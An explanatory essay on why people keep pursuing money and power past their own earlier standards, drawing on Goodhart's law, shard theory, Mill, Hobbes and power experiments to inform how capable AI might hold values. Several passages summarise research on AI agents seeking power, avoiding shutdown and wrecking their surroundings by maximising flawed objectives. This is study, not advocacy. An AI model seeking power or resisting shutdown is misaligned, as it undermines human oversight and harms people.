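# What people do when their power grows, and what it suggests about capable AI

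## What does it mean to pursue a proxy, and why look at people who gained power?

In December 1868, Andrew Carnegie, a 33-year-old railroad man and investor, wrote himself a note resolving never to earn more than $50,000 a year. When he sold his steel company in 1901, he was among the richest people in the world.

People whose wealth or power grows enormously sometimes keep pursuing money, office or admiration well past the point they once said would be enough. Historians and psychologists study this for its own sake, but it also matters in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think the way humans hold their values is the best available evidence about how a capable AI might hold its own. If they are right, it is worth knowing what happens to people's values once they can get nearly anything.

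### Power, status and proxies

Power here means the ability to get one's way over other people or over resources, so having more followers, money or options counts as having more power. Psychologists usually define it more narrowly. In *Redefining power in social psychology*, Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025) describe the field's dominant definition as unequal control over things that others value, such as money, food, approval and information. They consider this too narrow, since a group can also hold power by deciding which questions come up for discussion or by shaping what everyone else regards as natural. The wider literature also separates power over other people's outcomes from power over one's own, which *A two-factor scale of perceived power* calls social and personal power. A retired millionaire with no employees has plenty of personal power but not much social power. Both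 kinds count here because either can grow beyond what the person holding it once thought proper.

Status is the respect that others grant a person. A celebrated poet may have high status without any power, while a landlord has power over his tenants even if they all detest him. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of human children with other primates, makes the same distinction, basing power on giving or withholding what others want and status on their admiration. Bettache and colleagues report that power and status are nearly synonymous in some societies and entirely disconnected in others, so a man who clings to office may want esteem in one country and something else in another.

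A proxy is something a person pursues because it usually goes with what they care about. Money is a proxy for security. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives everyday examples such as step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Using these proxies is reasonable, because what people care about is often hard to measure, and a person who refused all proxies would have trouble deciding anything.

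Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody pursues it hard. It comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to Keith Hoskin and credit Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

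Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with skill, so the team ends up with some very tall people who can't play. This problem is mild, and ordinary statistical caution handles most of it. A more serious version, extremal Goodhart, occurs when someone pursues a proxy so hard that they leave the range in which it was correlated with the goal. It is harder to anticipate because everything seems fine until the scale changes. People who gain great power or wealth go through this kind of change in scale.

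### A small example with wealth

Let wealth *w*, in millions of dollars, be the proxy, and let the true benefit to its owner be

V(w) = ln w − w/10.

The logarithm stands for what money buys, since each extra million buys less than the last. The subtracted term stands for the lost time, worry and neglected friends that come with a fortune, and it grows in proportion to the fortune. The formula is an illustration that uses round numbers for convenience, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

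| Wealth w (millions) | True benefit V(w) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 50 | −1.09 |

The slope of V is 1/w − 1/10, which is zero at w = 10, so each added dollar increases the benefit up to ten million and reduces it after that. The loss is small at first. Going from 10 to 11 million lowers V by less than 0.005, while going from 40 to 41 million lowers it by about 0.075. A little past 37 million, the owner is worse off than with the original one million, even though the proxy has risen the whole way.

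Someone who wants V and uses wealth as a guide to it behaves the same as someone who just wants wealth, as long as each has less than ten million and a chance to gain a little more. An observer couldn't tell them apart, and quite possibly they couldn't say themselves which motive they had. Past ten million, the person who wants V stops seeking more, while the wealth-seeker carries on. The main reason to look at people who gained power is that ordinary life mostly stays within the range where the two motives produce the same conduct.

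The penalty term may seem contrived, since it makes the proxy fail by construction. Neth examines a more principled way to get one, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which resources are limited and the proxy measures only some of the features that matter. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it omits falls to its minimum, because any resources still going to those features could raise the proxy instead. In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true value is x + y. True value is highest when both features are at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Someone who pursues happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If they started with both at 3, true value would fall from 6 to about 4.25.

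But if they had begun at 2 and 2, the same single-minded pursuit would have left them slightly better off, so even in this model the damage depends on the starting point. Neth's condition for real harm is that some neglected feature starts above its minimum and matters enough that losing it completely would leave things worse than the status quo, however much the proxy gained. That seems very likely to hold for a person with a family, friends and some free evenings. The result also concerns only the long run. There is no date by which things must turn bad, and a human career may be too short to reach that point.

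Pursuing a proxy very hard can also keep improving the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask how the average value of the goal changes as one selects for higher proxy readings. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, a proxy reading above 100 goes with a goal of about 80 on average. The proxy becomes a worse guide to differences among the top cases, but the goal keeps rising, which they call the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. They construct a case of this in which the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare, and large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, so extremely high proxy readings nearly always result from large errors.

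The wealth formula is an example of the strong form. Without the penalty, it becomes V(w) = ln w, and the fifty-millionth dollar adds almost no value but does no harm. An outsider can't tell from a balance sheet which version better describes an actual fortune, so a fixed dollar threshold is a poor test of whether someone has gone astray. A better test is the person's prior standard, which is what they said, before gaining power or wealth, would be proper conduct or enough.

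### Two theories of value that read the record differently

Shard theory is the view that rewards build many learned values, each active in certain contexts, rather than one goal that the agent maximises. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set it out in a series of online essays, *Shard Theory*. They start with a hungry baby who sips some juice. The sugar sets off a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing just beforehand, such as noticing the pouch and reaching for it. After enough repetitions, the child has a shard, which is a cluster of habits of thought that push towards juice when juice seems to be around. Other shards grow around things like people, praise and safety.

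On this view, an adult has many such influences. Each is strong in situations like the ones that formed it and fairly weak elsewhere. A decision depends on which influences are active at the time and how they reinforce or oppose each other. A fondness for money would be one such influence. Someone might care about money more than they would like and still, on a given evening, choose their daughter's school play over a chance to earn more. Turner argues along these lines that values can be imperfect without being dangerous.

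In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope gave two reasons for people who work on AI to study how humans form their values, including how babies come to like juice. The first is that people who want an AI to act in line with human values need to know what those values are and how they change. The second, bolder reason is that the safest way to reproduce something one doesn't fully understand is to copy the process that made it. A photograph of a painting is more accurate than a hand-painted copy in everything the camera records, but the hand-painted copy may also get the brushwork and the smell of the paint partly right, without anyone having listed them. Pope also holds that the brain and today's neural networks learn in broadly similar ways, from prediction with some reward on top. How much we can learn about AI from the human record depends heavily on that last claim.

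Value fragility is the claim that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values loses nearly everything of worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed it in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. In the best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing again and again. Given control of the universe, it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. The claim is more limited than its reputation, because Yudkowsky wrote that more than one such omission would ruin everything, and expressly did not say that every omission would.

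The example depends on the mind being able to do as it likes. With only a job and a small flat, the same mind would be a harmless neighbour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this dependence mathematically. Its agent maximises a fixed score that depends only on outcomes and imperfectly captures what the designer wants. In the paper's comparison, a robot with an untrained network for a brain falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary score does everything in its power to maximise it, and probably wrecks its surroundings. Under the paper's conditions, virtually any score a designer could practically specify leads a capable enough agent to results closer to that destruction than to the first robot's harmless failure. Limiting the agent's ability to the right level makes the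 results valuable as well as safe, even though the objective is just as flawed.

Applied to people, this suggests that most of them may be decent and moderate because they can't do very much. Their colleagues can quit, their neighbours can talk, and their bank can demand repayment. A shard theorist would answer that the theorem concerns an agent with one fixed score over outcomes, and that people don't have one. The disagreement seems to depend on whether people are that sort of agent. The mathematics can't settle this, and observing people with modest means doesn't help much, because they behave much the same on either view.

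If the two views differ, they should predict different behavior from people with vast resources. If these people mostly keep to the limits they once accepted, and their affections, scruples and hobbies still influence what they do, then it looks fairly safe to give power to an agent with a bundle of context-bound values. If they mostly don't, then everyone else's moderation is weak evidence of anything, since it may only reflect limited resources.

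Neither result would settle the question. The richest person alive still has to sleep and persuade other people to do things, and has far less power than Yudkowsky had in mind, so good behaviour at that level proves little about levels far beyond it. Overshooting is also ambiguous, because a magnate with ten times the money he once called enough may still be a good father and a keen gardener, which is far from losing nearly everything of worth.

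### A test for having gone too far

Stories about greedy tycoons and ageing presidents are easy to collect, and most of them show less than they seem to. A case counts as the pursuit of a proxy past its use only if all of the following hold:

- (a) the person's means grew a great deal;
- (b) a prior standard is on record;
- (c) the person's conduct passed that standard;
- (d) the excess was not merely useful for some other aim;
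- (e) the person did not change the standard for good reasons.

Public records usually show how much a person's power grew and what they did with it. It is harder to establish what standard they held beforehand for how much would be enough. Few people write this down, and those who do may be unusually worried about the answer. Some recorded standards are also meant only to win support. A rebel who promises elections within two years may be recruiting allies and have no view on how long anyone should govern. A private memo is better evidence than a speech. These are ordinary difficulties of historical work, and more research helps.

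Condition (d), that the excess served no other aim, is hard to establish, and more research may not help. Instrumental pursuit means seeking something because it serves a further aim, and stopping when it no longer does. Money and power serve nearly every aim, so one can nearly always point to a further one. Carnegie gave most of his fortune away, and one could say that every million above his limit was meant for a library. The same problem appears in the wealth formula. Suppose money benefits someone k times as much because they have that much more to do with it, so that V(w) = k ln w − w/10. The peak then moves from 10 million to 10k million. A person with k = 5 is at their best with 50 million, while a person with k = 1 and the same amount is at −1.09. Someone who sees only the 50 million can't tell whether it belongs to a philanthropist at the peak or a hoarder far beyond it.

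We can get evidence about whether someone wants money or power for a further aim by watching what they do when that aim is met, or when an easier way to meet it appears. Someone who wanted money for a hospital should slow down once the hospital has its endowment. Someone who held on to office to finish a reform should be willing to let a capable ally finish it. If they keep going and find a new purpose each time the old one no longer applies, it is less likely that they wanted money or power only as a means. It is still possible, because a person may really have many hospitals they want to fund.

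Condition (e), that the standard did not change for good reasons, is harder still, because people are supposed to learn. A young man may decide what income is sufficient without knowing what children cost, and a politician who swore to serve one term may not have expected a war. If we held people to every early resolution, we would treat growing up as corruption. In the AXRP interview, Pope distinguishes changes in oneself that one would endorse on reflection from those one would not, which is the right distinction here. Hardly anybody would mind taking a pill that improved their programming in a particular language. They would be more likely to object to one that made them want more money than their friends, though they might stop objecting once they had taken it.

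People can't easily judge afterwards whether a change in their values was good, because they have already changed. If power shifts a person's values, it probably also shifts which reasons strike that person as good. Yoweri Museveni, who took power in Uganda in 1986 complaining of African leaders who overstayed, later explained that he had meant leaders who overstay without elections. He may have meant that all along. A revised standard deserves more trust when the person gave the reasons for it before the limit came into view, would accept the same reasons from a rival, and then keeps to a new limit that actually constrains them. The best check would be to ask the person, as they were before they gained money or office, whether they accept the revision, but we can only guess their answer from whatever letters and speeches they left behind.

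## How can money or power turn from a means into an end?

Carnegie could have broken his limit of $50,000 a year for several different reasons. He might have come to love money for itself. He might have kept making deals because deals had paid off for thirty years and he no longer asked what they were for. Getting rich might have brought out a taste for being on top that he didn't know he had when he wrote the note. Or his aims might have stayed the same, and he found that more money served them better. Philosophers and psychologists have defended all four explanations. They are hard to tell apart while a person is still gaining money or power, and the differences show mostly once gaining more no longer brings anything else.

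### Association

Aristotle thought that wealth had a natural limit because a household needs only a certain stock of food, tools and money to live well. In the same way, doctors want as much health as possible, but only as much medicine as that requires. He also saw that people who made money ignored this limit and kept accumulating it for as long as they could.

Aristotle gave two explanations, which don't quite fit together. The first is that people confuse supplying a household with making money. They began with barter, adopted coin because goods are awkward to carry, and then discovered that trade could turn coin into more coin. Since both activities use coin, people come to believe that the point of a household is to increase its money. A good argument could in principle correct this mistake. The second is that people's desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means to satisfy them.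 Argument won't help there, because they have reasoned correctly from what they want.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill explained how this can happen without a mistake or boundless appetites. He argued that people at first want money only for what it buys. But money is present nearly every time they get something they want, so eventually they come to take pleasure in the money itself. Their wish to possess it can then become stronger than their wish to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. Mill thought power and fame worked similarly, except that each also brings some immediate pleasure. He believed most of their appeal still comes from how greatly they help people get other things they want. The economist Christopher Carroll later built a model of saving in which the rich want wealth for itself, as Mill described.

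Mill approved of this mechanism. He thought people come to love virtue in the same way, and that life would be poor if people could enjoy only the things that pleased them originally. He objected to the love of money or power only once it does more harm than good to the general happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore complained that Mill contradicted himself by saying that people can desire money for itself while also holding that they desire only pleasure. Mill had explained that money, once loved, becomes part of happiness, much as music is. Moore's complaint damages Mill's proof of utilitarianism more than his account of how means become ends, which could be right even if people desire many things besides pleasure.

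If the psychology is right, though, "proxy" eventually stops being the right word. An old miser who counts his coins is getting what he now wants, so nothing has gone wrong by his current standards, and the change is visible only when we compare them with the standards he used to have.

Mill relied mostly on introspection and watching other people. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews experiments that test the idea on animals. In one of them, by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off the sugar water by pairing it with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, and the rats still pressed it. The rats were apparently working for the cue itself, because they now avoided the only thing it had ever led to.

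In another experiment, by Rescorla, animals learned that a cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the cue. When Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli concludes that a signal close to the food remains partly a means to it, while a more distant signal can become attractive entirely in its own right. Money could well be such a signal, since many steps separate a bank balance from a meal. But Rescorla measured the animals' conditioned reactions, and nobody has yet tested whether they would also work to obtain the tone.

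Another experiment suggests why being satisfied doesn't automatically stop people from seeking more. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat their fill. While the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. Once it delivered food again, the full rats gave up after a few tries. They had never eaten this food when full and had to find out that they didn't want it. A very rich person may never learn this so clearly, because food becomes unpleasant to someone who has eaten too much, whereas another ten million dollars produces hardly any sensation.

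The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. In one of his examples, a sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a businessman who has been financially secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans.

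William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, objected that if means could turn into drives, people who have perfected walking or getting dressed should feel an ever stronger urge to do it, and they don't. Allport conceded the point and amended the theory to say that unfinished pursuits drive people. A child learning to walk will walk for its own sake, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Scholarship and art continue to motivate people because nobody ever completes them.

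The amendment matters a good deal for money and power. There is always a larger fortune to make, so the love of money should last, but a politician who wanted office to pass one law might well lose interest after it passed. However, Allport drew his misers and businessmen from common observation, and he had no way to check that their original reasons had gone. The businessman who went broke, for example, may have cared about those plans all along.

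### Reward learning

Someone can also keep acquiring money or power without particularly wanting the results. Mill wrote that the will grows out of desire but that habit can take it over, and people then keep doing things they once had a reason to do.

Shard theory's account of the baby and the juice suggests how such a pattern might form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, applies the same account to friendship, where a friend's smile is the reward and strengthens thoughts such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. For a financier, the reward might be a successful purchase, which would strengthen an interest in a rival's weakness and the idea of making an offer. After a few hundred deals, seeing a weak rival would be enough to make the financier think about an offer, whether or not they had any use for the company.

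One could observe the difference between this and Mill's story. If reward has built an influence that is active only in certain settings, the urge to acquire should fade when the person leaves them. A financier who moves to a farm should feel much less of it, though it might return on a visit to the old office. If the financier has come to love money itself, as in Mill's story, that love should remain after the move.

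Rats do seem to form habits of this kind. Allport cited some that learned a task while hungry and often still performed it when full, and others that kept taking a long path to the goal for a while after learning a short one. The evidence from people is much weaker than everyday talk about habits would suggest. Experimenters usually test for a habit by training someone to do something for a reward, making the reward worthless and seeing whether the person carries on. Tricomi and colleagues found the expected pattern when participants pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of them until it no longer appealed. Those with one day of training cut back on pressing for that snack, while those with three days kept going.

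Other researchers have not been able to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits in people through extra training. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the other standard test, in which responding now prevents the reward, did not detect habits either.

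Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that much of the apparent habit in the snack experiments came from people who still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, so they could sensibly save them for later. The researchers replaced food with money and made one of the two outcomes cost the participant money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three. The extra training made no difference, and most participants in both groups adjusted to the change. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

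Pressing keys for three days is a poor model of thirty years in business, so these failures don't rule out habits of acquisition, but they do make it unlikely that such habits are simple reflexes. In experiments, people show habits when forced to respond very quickly, but the same people act on their goals when they have a little more time. Buying a railway takes months of negotiating and arranging loans, with many chances to stop and think, so a reflex could hardly carry someone through it. Whatever persists must be able to guide planning. Shard theory allows for this, since reward strengthens thoughts as well as movements, but an influence that can guide elaborate plans to get money is already quite close to what Mill called a love of money. The main remaining difference is that the influence depends on the setting.

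### An evolved response

In both explanations, a person acquires the new end through a long history of rewards. Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 that people have the response to power from the start but don't know about it until they gain power.

The argument is that in an ancestral tribe, a man who gained power and used it to take more wives and feed his children better left more descendants. But no one will follow a man who announces this plan, and people are not very good liars. Natural selection would therefore favour men who sincerely believed that the current chiefs were corrupt and that the tribe needed them removed, and who then enjoyed power once they had it. The young revolutionary has no hidden plan, even an unconscious one. When he wins, it will just seem right to him that he should get some reward for his work and that his own children deserve help. He may still think he rules for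 the good of the tribe.

This account makes a more specific prediction than the learning accounts do. A person could sincerely hold a standard before gaining power and break it soon afterward, without a long run of rewards in between. Voters could then infer very little about a candidate's conduct in office from the candidate's sincerity.

Yudkowsky's direct evidence was his own experience. While drafting his side of the story after a reporter wrote an unfair piece about him, he realised that he could make the reporter look bad and no one would challenge him. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure, which he compared to the high of making a discovery and which took a few minutes to pass. He concluded that the temptation is real and that people can overcome it. This is one man's recollection, and the pleasure has other possible explanations. One reader of the argument suggested that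 people, like crows, enjoy finding out what they can get away with, which would produce the same thrill without any special appetite for power.

Yudkowsky himself raised a larger difficulty. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be more egalitarian than farming tribes, and the men in them push back against anyone who rises too far above the rest. If our ancestors had no chiefs, selection could hardly have shaped how they behaved as chiefs. This objection can be partly answered, since bands would not need to resist would-be chiefs unless some members wanted to be chief, and small advantages in meat or mates could still have mattered. But the explanation would then have to assume smaller rewards and constant resistance, and Yudkowsky did not revise it to do so.

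Another reader objected that the theory fits the worst cases badly. Hitler and Stalin had nearly total power and used it to get more power and hurt their enemies. Neither lived nearly as indulgently as the theory would predict for a man with millions of subjects. One could reply that people evolved to want power itself and not what it brings, or that no ancestral leader ruled more than a few thousand people, so evolution didn't prepare anyone to rule millions. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because if it fits both luxury and austerity, a ruler's style of living is no evidence either way.

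It is also doubtful that revolutionaries often had different standards before they gained power. The young Stalin might have agreed that achieving communism justified sending a great many opponents to the camps. If so, power gave him the opportunity to act on his standards but didn't change them.

A rival suggestion is that morality is mainly a way for people of roughly equal power to settle conflicts, so someone with far more power needs it less and will compromise less. This explanation doesn't depend on evolved appetites, so it would apply to any agents whose wants conflict. It is an open question whether an AI could have anything like those appetites.

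### No change of ends

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that everyone has a lifelong "restless desire of power after power." He attributed this to prudence rather than greed. A man content with moderate power may still seek more, because he can't be sure of keeping what he has without it. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

Suppose each of two rulers wants 10 units of force for ordinary purposes, plus k times the other's force. If k is 0.5, both can stop at 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If k is 1.2, because each wants a margin of superiority, there is no level at which both can stop. Starting from 10 each, they go to 22, then 36.4, then about 53.7, and continue for as long as they can pay. Neither ruler values force for its own sake, and either would gladly disarm if the other could be trusted to do the same. The figures are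 invented, but they show that accumulating power without limit does not prove that power has become an end.

Power is also useful to people who have no rivals, because it serves almost any aim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves a version of this for idealised agents that collect rewards as they move between possible states. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, the best course for most reward functions is to keep a range of options open. An ideal agent with a randomly chosen reward function would therefore probably seek power, so its doing so wouldn't show that it valued power for its own sake. However, the proof covers only agents that choose perfectly, and people might seek more power than their aims require.

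Hobbes thought insecurity was only part of why people seek more power. Some men, he wrote, enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest and carry these further than their security requires. They are part of the reason moderate people have to expand their power too. Once kings have made themselves safe, they develop a new desire, which may be for fame from new conquests, for ease and sensual pleasure, or for admiration of some skill. The purely instrumental account includes only part of Hobbes's view, the argument that people seek power because it keeps them safe and is useful for many ends.

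Psychologists have had a similar argument about money. In *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), Lea and Webley contrast a tool, which people want for what it gets them, with a drug, which imitates the effect of a natural incentive without the biological benefit. They think money acts as both, and that its usefulness can't fully explain why people want it.

It may be hard to say how seeking power as an end differs from seeking it as a means. Turner argues in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* that AI agents may come to prefer power for its own sake as well as for instrumental reasons. A commenter replied that the two would look the same. The commenter argued that a capable agent saves for emergencies it can't foresee, much as people buy insurance, and that every agent must have some part that acts without asking why. Turner answered that he meant the agent as a whole, which would seek power even when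 no broader plan called for it. The distinction is real if there are situations in which power serves no plan, and the commenter is right that everyday caution isn't one of them.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Three observations would help: whether people stop at satiety, the point at which more money or power gets them nothing else they want; whether they act against a standard they previously held; and how soon they do so. The timing is informative because an evolved response could appear within weeks, while association and reward learning need a history of experience.

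Another useful question is whether people keep pursuing power once what they have is safe. This is the hardest test for the instrumental account, but safety is difficult to judge from outside. Leaving office can be dangerous for a ruler, and a frightened ruler may see threats that historians don't. Private fortunes offer a cleaner test, since a billionaire who stops accumulating money doesn't risk a coup. More than one account can also be true of the same person. Someone might seek power for protection, come to enjoy it, and continue out of habit after the enjoyment has gone. The table shows what we would expect to see if each account were the whole explanation.

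| Account | Stops at satiety? | Acts against a prior standard? | Continues when power is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | No, possession still pleases | Yes, gradually | Yes, in any setting |
| Reward learning | Slowly, sooner in a new setting | Yes, mostly in familiar settings | Yes, while the old cues remain |
| Evolved response | Probably not | Yes, perhaps soon after gaining power | Yes, holding power is pleasant |
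| No change of ends | Yes | Only if the old limit blocks an unchanged aim | Only if more power still serves another aim |

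## Do people given power in an experiment break the standards they set beforehand?

Experimenters can assign power at random. If the people given power then behave differently from everyone else, selection can't explain the difference, because nobody sought or won the position. But power in a laboratory is small and rarely lasts more than an hour or two.

The psychologist David Kipnis ran the best-known early experiment on this question in 1972. He had 28 business students manage workers in a simulated company. Half could raise or cut workers' pay or transfer them, while the other half could only talk to them. As MacLellan (2013) recounts in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, the managers with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 32 of them, or 16 percent. They rated the workers' performance lower than the other managers did, and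 were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to pay rather than motivation. Only 35 percent wanted to meet a worker over a coffee or a coke afterwards, compared with 79 percent of the managers without powers. With about 14 managers in each group, those percentages represent about 5 and 11 people.

It isn't clear that any of these managers did something wrong. Someone who can offer a raise will probably offer one, and the managers without powers used persuasion every time because they had nothing else. The coolness of the managers with powers towards their workers is more interesting, but Kipnis had no record of how they thought they ought to treat workers, so there is no stated standard to compare their behaviour with.

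MacLellan could find no replication and attempted a small one, with seven managers. Those with powers made threats in one attempt out of twelve. That figure leaves out other uses of power, such as raises, which every manager with powers had offered. The workers were fictitious, and three of the seven managers openly suspected it. We can learn almost nothing from this pilot about whether Kipnis's result holds.

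### One choice, with more or less power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave leaders real money to divide. For the first of two experiments, they recruited 478 people from business classes at a Swiss university and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how much to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could give up 10 points so that everyone got 210, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' combined pay by 60. The researchers call this last option antisocial because it shrinks the total, though they didn't use that word with participants.

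In this experiment, more power meant more followers or more options. Leaders had either one follower or three. Some had only the options above, while others could also take 150 extra points, which lost the followers 180. The chance of a leader making either of the antisocial choices rose from 39 percent at the lowest level of power to 78 percent at the highest.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) ran nearly the same game at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table compares the two sets of results. The first column of figures gives chances predicted by a statistical model, and the second gives the actual share of leaders.

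| Leader's power | Antisocial choices, Bendahan and colleagues | Antisocial choices, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but extra followers did so only in the first. Giurge and colleagues had their leaders fill in a long questionnaire about moral dilemmas before choosing. This may have made them more scrupulous in general, but it is less clear why it would cancel the effect of having more followers.

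Even the effect of the extra option is somewhat fragile. Giurge and colleagues left out 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that their followers might have identified them, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when these leaders were included. They suggest that people behave better when others might identify them, which is plausible, but 14 people are too few to establish it. In their statistical models, they also scored an even split as more selfish than the default, so the raw counts in the table are a better guide.

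### Standards set before anyone knew who would lead

Before assigning roles in their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants what a "responsible leader" should choose. About 81 percent picked the default, 16 percent the even split and 3.33 percent the antisocial option. The researchers announced these results to everyone before play began, so each leader knew the group's standard as well as their own.

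They then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. The default option now gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, and the antisocial option gave them 150 and 10. A randomly chosen 96 leaders kept one follower and the same options throughout. The other 72 got two more followers in the second stage. In the third, they also got a fourth option, which gave the leader 250 points and each follower 10. Leaders earned about $59 on average, so the stakes were fairly high for a laboratory experiment.

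This design meets conditions (a) and (b) of the test for having gone too far, because the leaders' means grew and their standard was recorded. It also makes condition (c), whether they broke that standard, easy to check. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option themselves, 46.81 percent of those with low power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19.40 percent of those whose power had grown.

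So more than half of the low-power leaders broke the standard too. Many people evidently take the money instead of doing what they think a responsible leader should do, and a leader with one helpless follower already has some power. The leaders also hadn't promised to be responsible. The two groups differed more strikingly in how often they broke the standard. About 20 percent of the low-power leaders took an antisocial option in at least half of their last ten decisions, compared with 52 percent of the high-power leaders.

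These comparisons overstate the effect of power, because the two groups already differed in the first stage, when they were playing the same game. The leaders who would later gain power made about 0.7 more antisocial choices out of five than the others did, a figure calculated from the published correlations. This difference was presumably due to chance, since the researchers assigned the groups at random. The gap grew to about 0.9 with the extra followers and to about 1.6 with the fourth option.

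Bendahan and colleagues' main analysis deals with this by measuring how much each leader changed, and it still shows a clear effect of power. But most of the change came with the fourth option. The effect of extra followers alone was borderline (p = 0.06), which fits Giurge and colleagues' version, where extra followers didn't matter. Giurge and colleagues didn't record a standard, so the result about broken standards seems to rest on Bendahan and colleagues' experiment alone.

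### A formula for giving in

Bendahan and colleagues explain the behaviour with a formula in which a leader weighs money against the discomfort of breaking a standard. Let x be how far the leader goes in their own favour. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a choice to the leader is

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0).

Here L is what the leader gets at x = 0, l is the gain from each further unit of x, and n is the most the standard allows. The last term is zero for a leader who stays within the standard. Each unit beyond the standard causes discomfort c(p), where p is the leader's power. The key assumption is that c(p) falls as p rises.

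In the second experiment, the default is x = 0, the antisocial option is x = 1 and the fourth option is x = 3. The payoffs give L = 100 and l = 50, so each unit of x is worth 50 points to the leader, and n = 0. Suppose that a leader with little power has c = 60. The antisocial option is then worth 100 + 50 − 60 = 90, which is less than the 100 from the default, so the leader keeps to the standard. If greater power reduces c to 40, the antisocial option is worth 110 and the fourth option is worth 100 + 150 − 120 = 130, so the same leader chooses the fourth option, the highest x the game allows. The values of c are invented, since the experiment didn't measure anyone's discomfort.

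In this formula, power reduces the weight of a scruple the leader already has. The leader's love of money (l) stays the same, and so does the standard the leader remembers (n). This doesn't quite match any of the accounts of how power becomes an end. A shard theorist could describe the scruple as a value that is strong in one setting and weaker in another.

The formula also predicts that nobody who breaks the standard will stop halfway, because once c is below 50, every further step raises the leader's net payoff. But in Giurge and colleagues' experiment, 21 of the 37 selfish leaders with four options took the milder antisocial option. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that having discomfort rise in a straight line with the violation is a simplification. If discomfort grows with the square of the violation, for example, a leader with c = 20 nets 130 from the milder option and 100 + 150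 − 180 = 70 from the fourth, and so stops at the milder one.

### Could the choices change while the leader stays the same?

When a leader takes the antisocial option, a single follower loses 60 points, while three followers lose 20 each. Suppose a leader will take 50 points as long as nobody loses more than 30. That leader would refuse with one follower and accept with three, without caring any less about anyone.

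Bendahan and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They kept the total loss constant because otherwise leaders with more followers would also have had more to gain. They add that power often works like this outside the laboratory. For example, an official who steals from the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer. That is true, but it may have more to do with how people add up harm than with what power does to them.

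Independent evidence suggests that people add up harm badly. In *Us and Them* (2014), Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues had people decide whether to benefit one person at the expense of a group. The average decider cared about everyone involved but gave similar weight to small and large groups, and so neglected large costs that fell on many people. This happened whether or not the decider gained anything. The published version, *One, Two, Many* (2017), reports that people who weren't selfish also imposed such costs. According to *One, two, many* (2016), a Goethe University Frankfurt notice about the research, up to two thirds of people are insensitive to group size.

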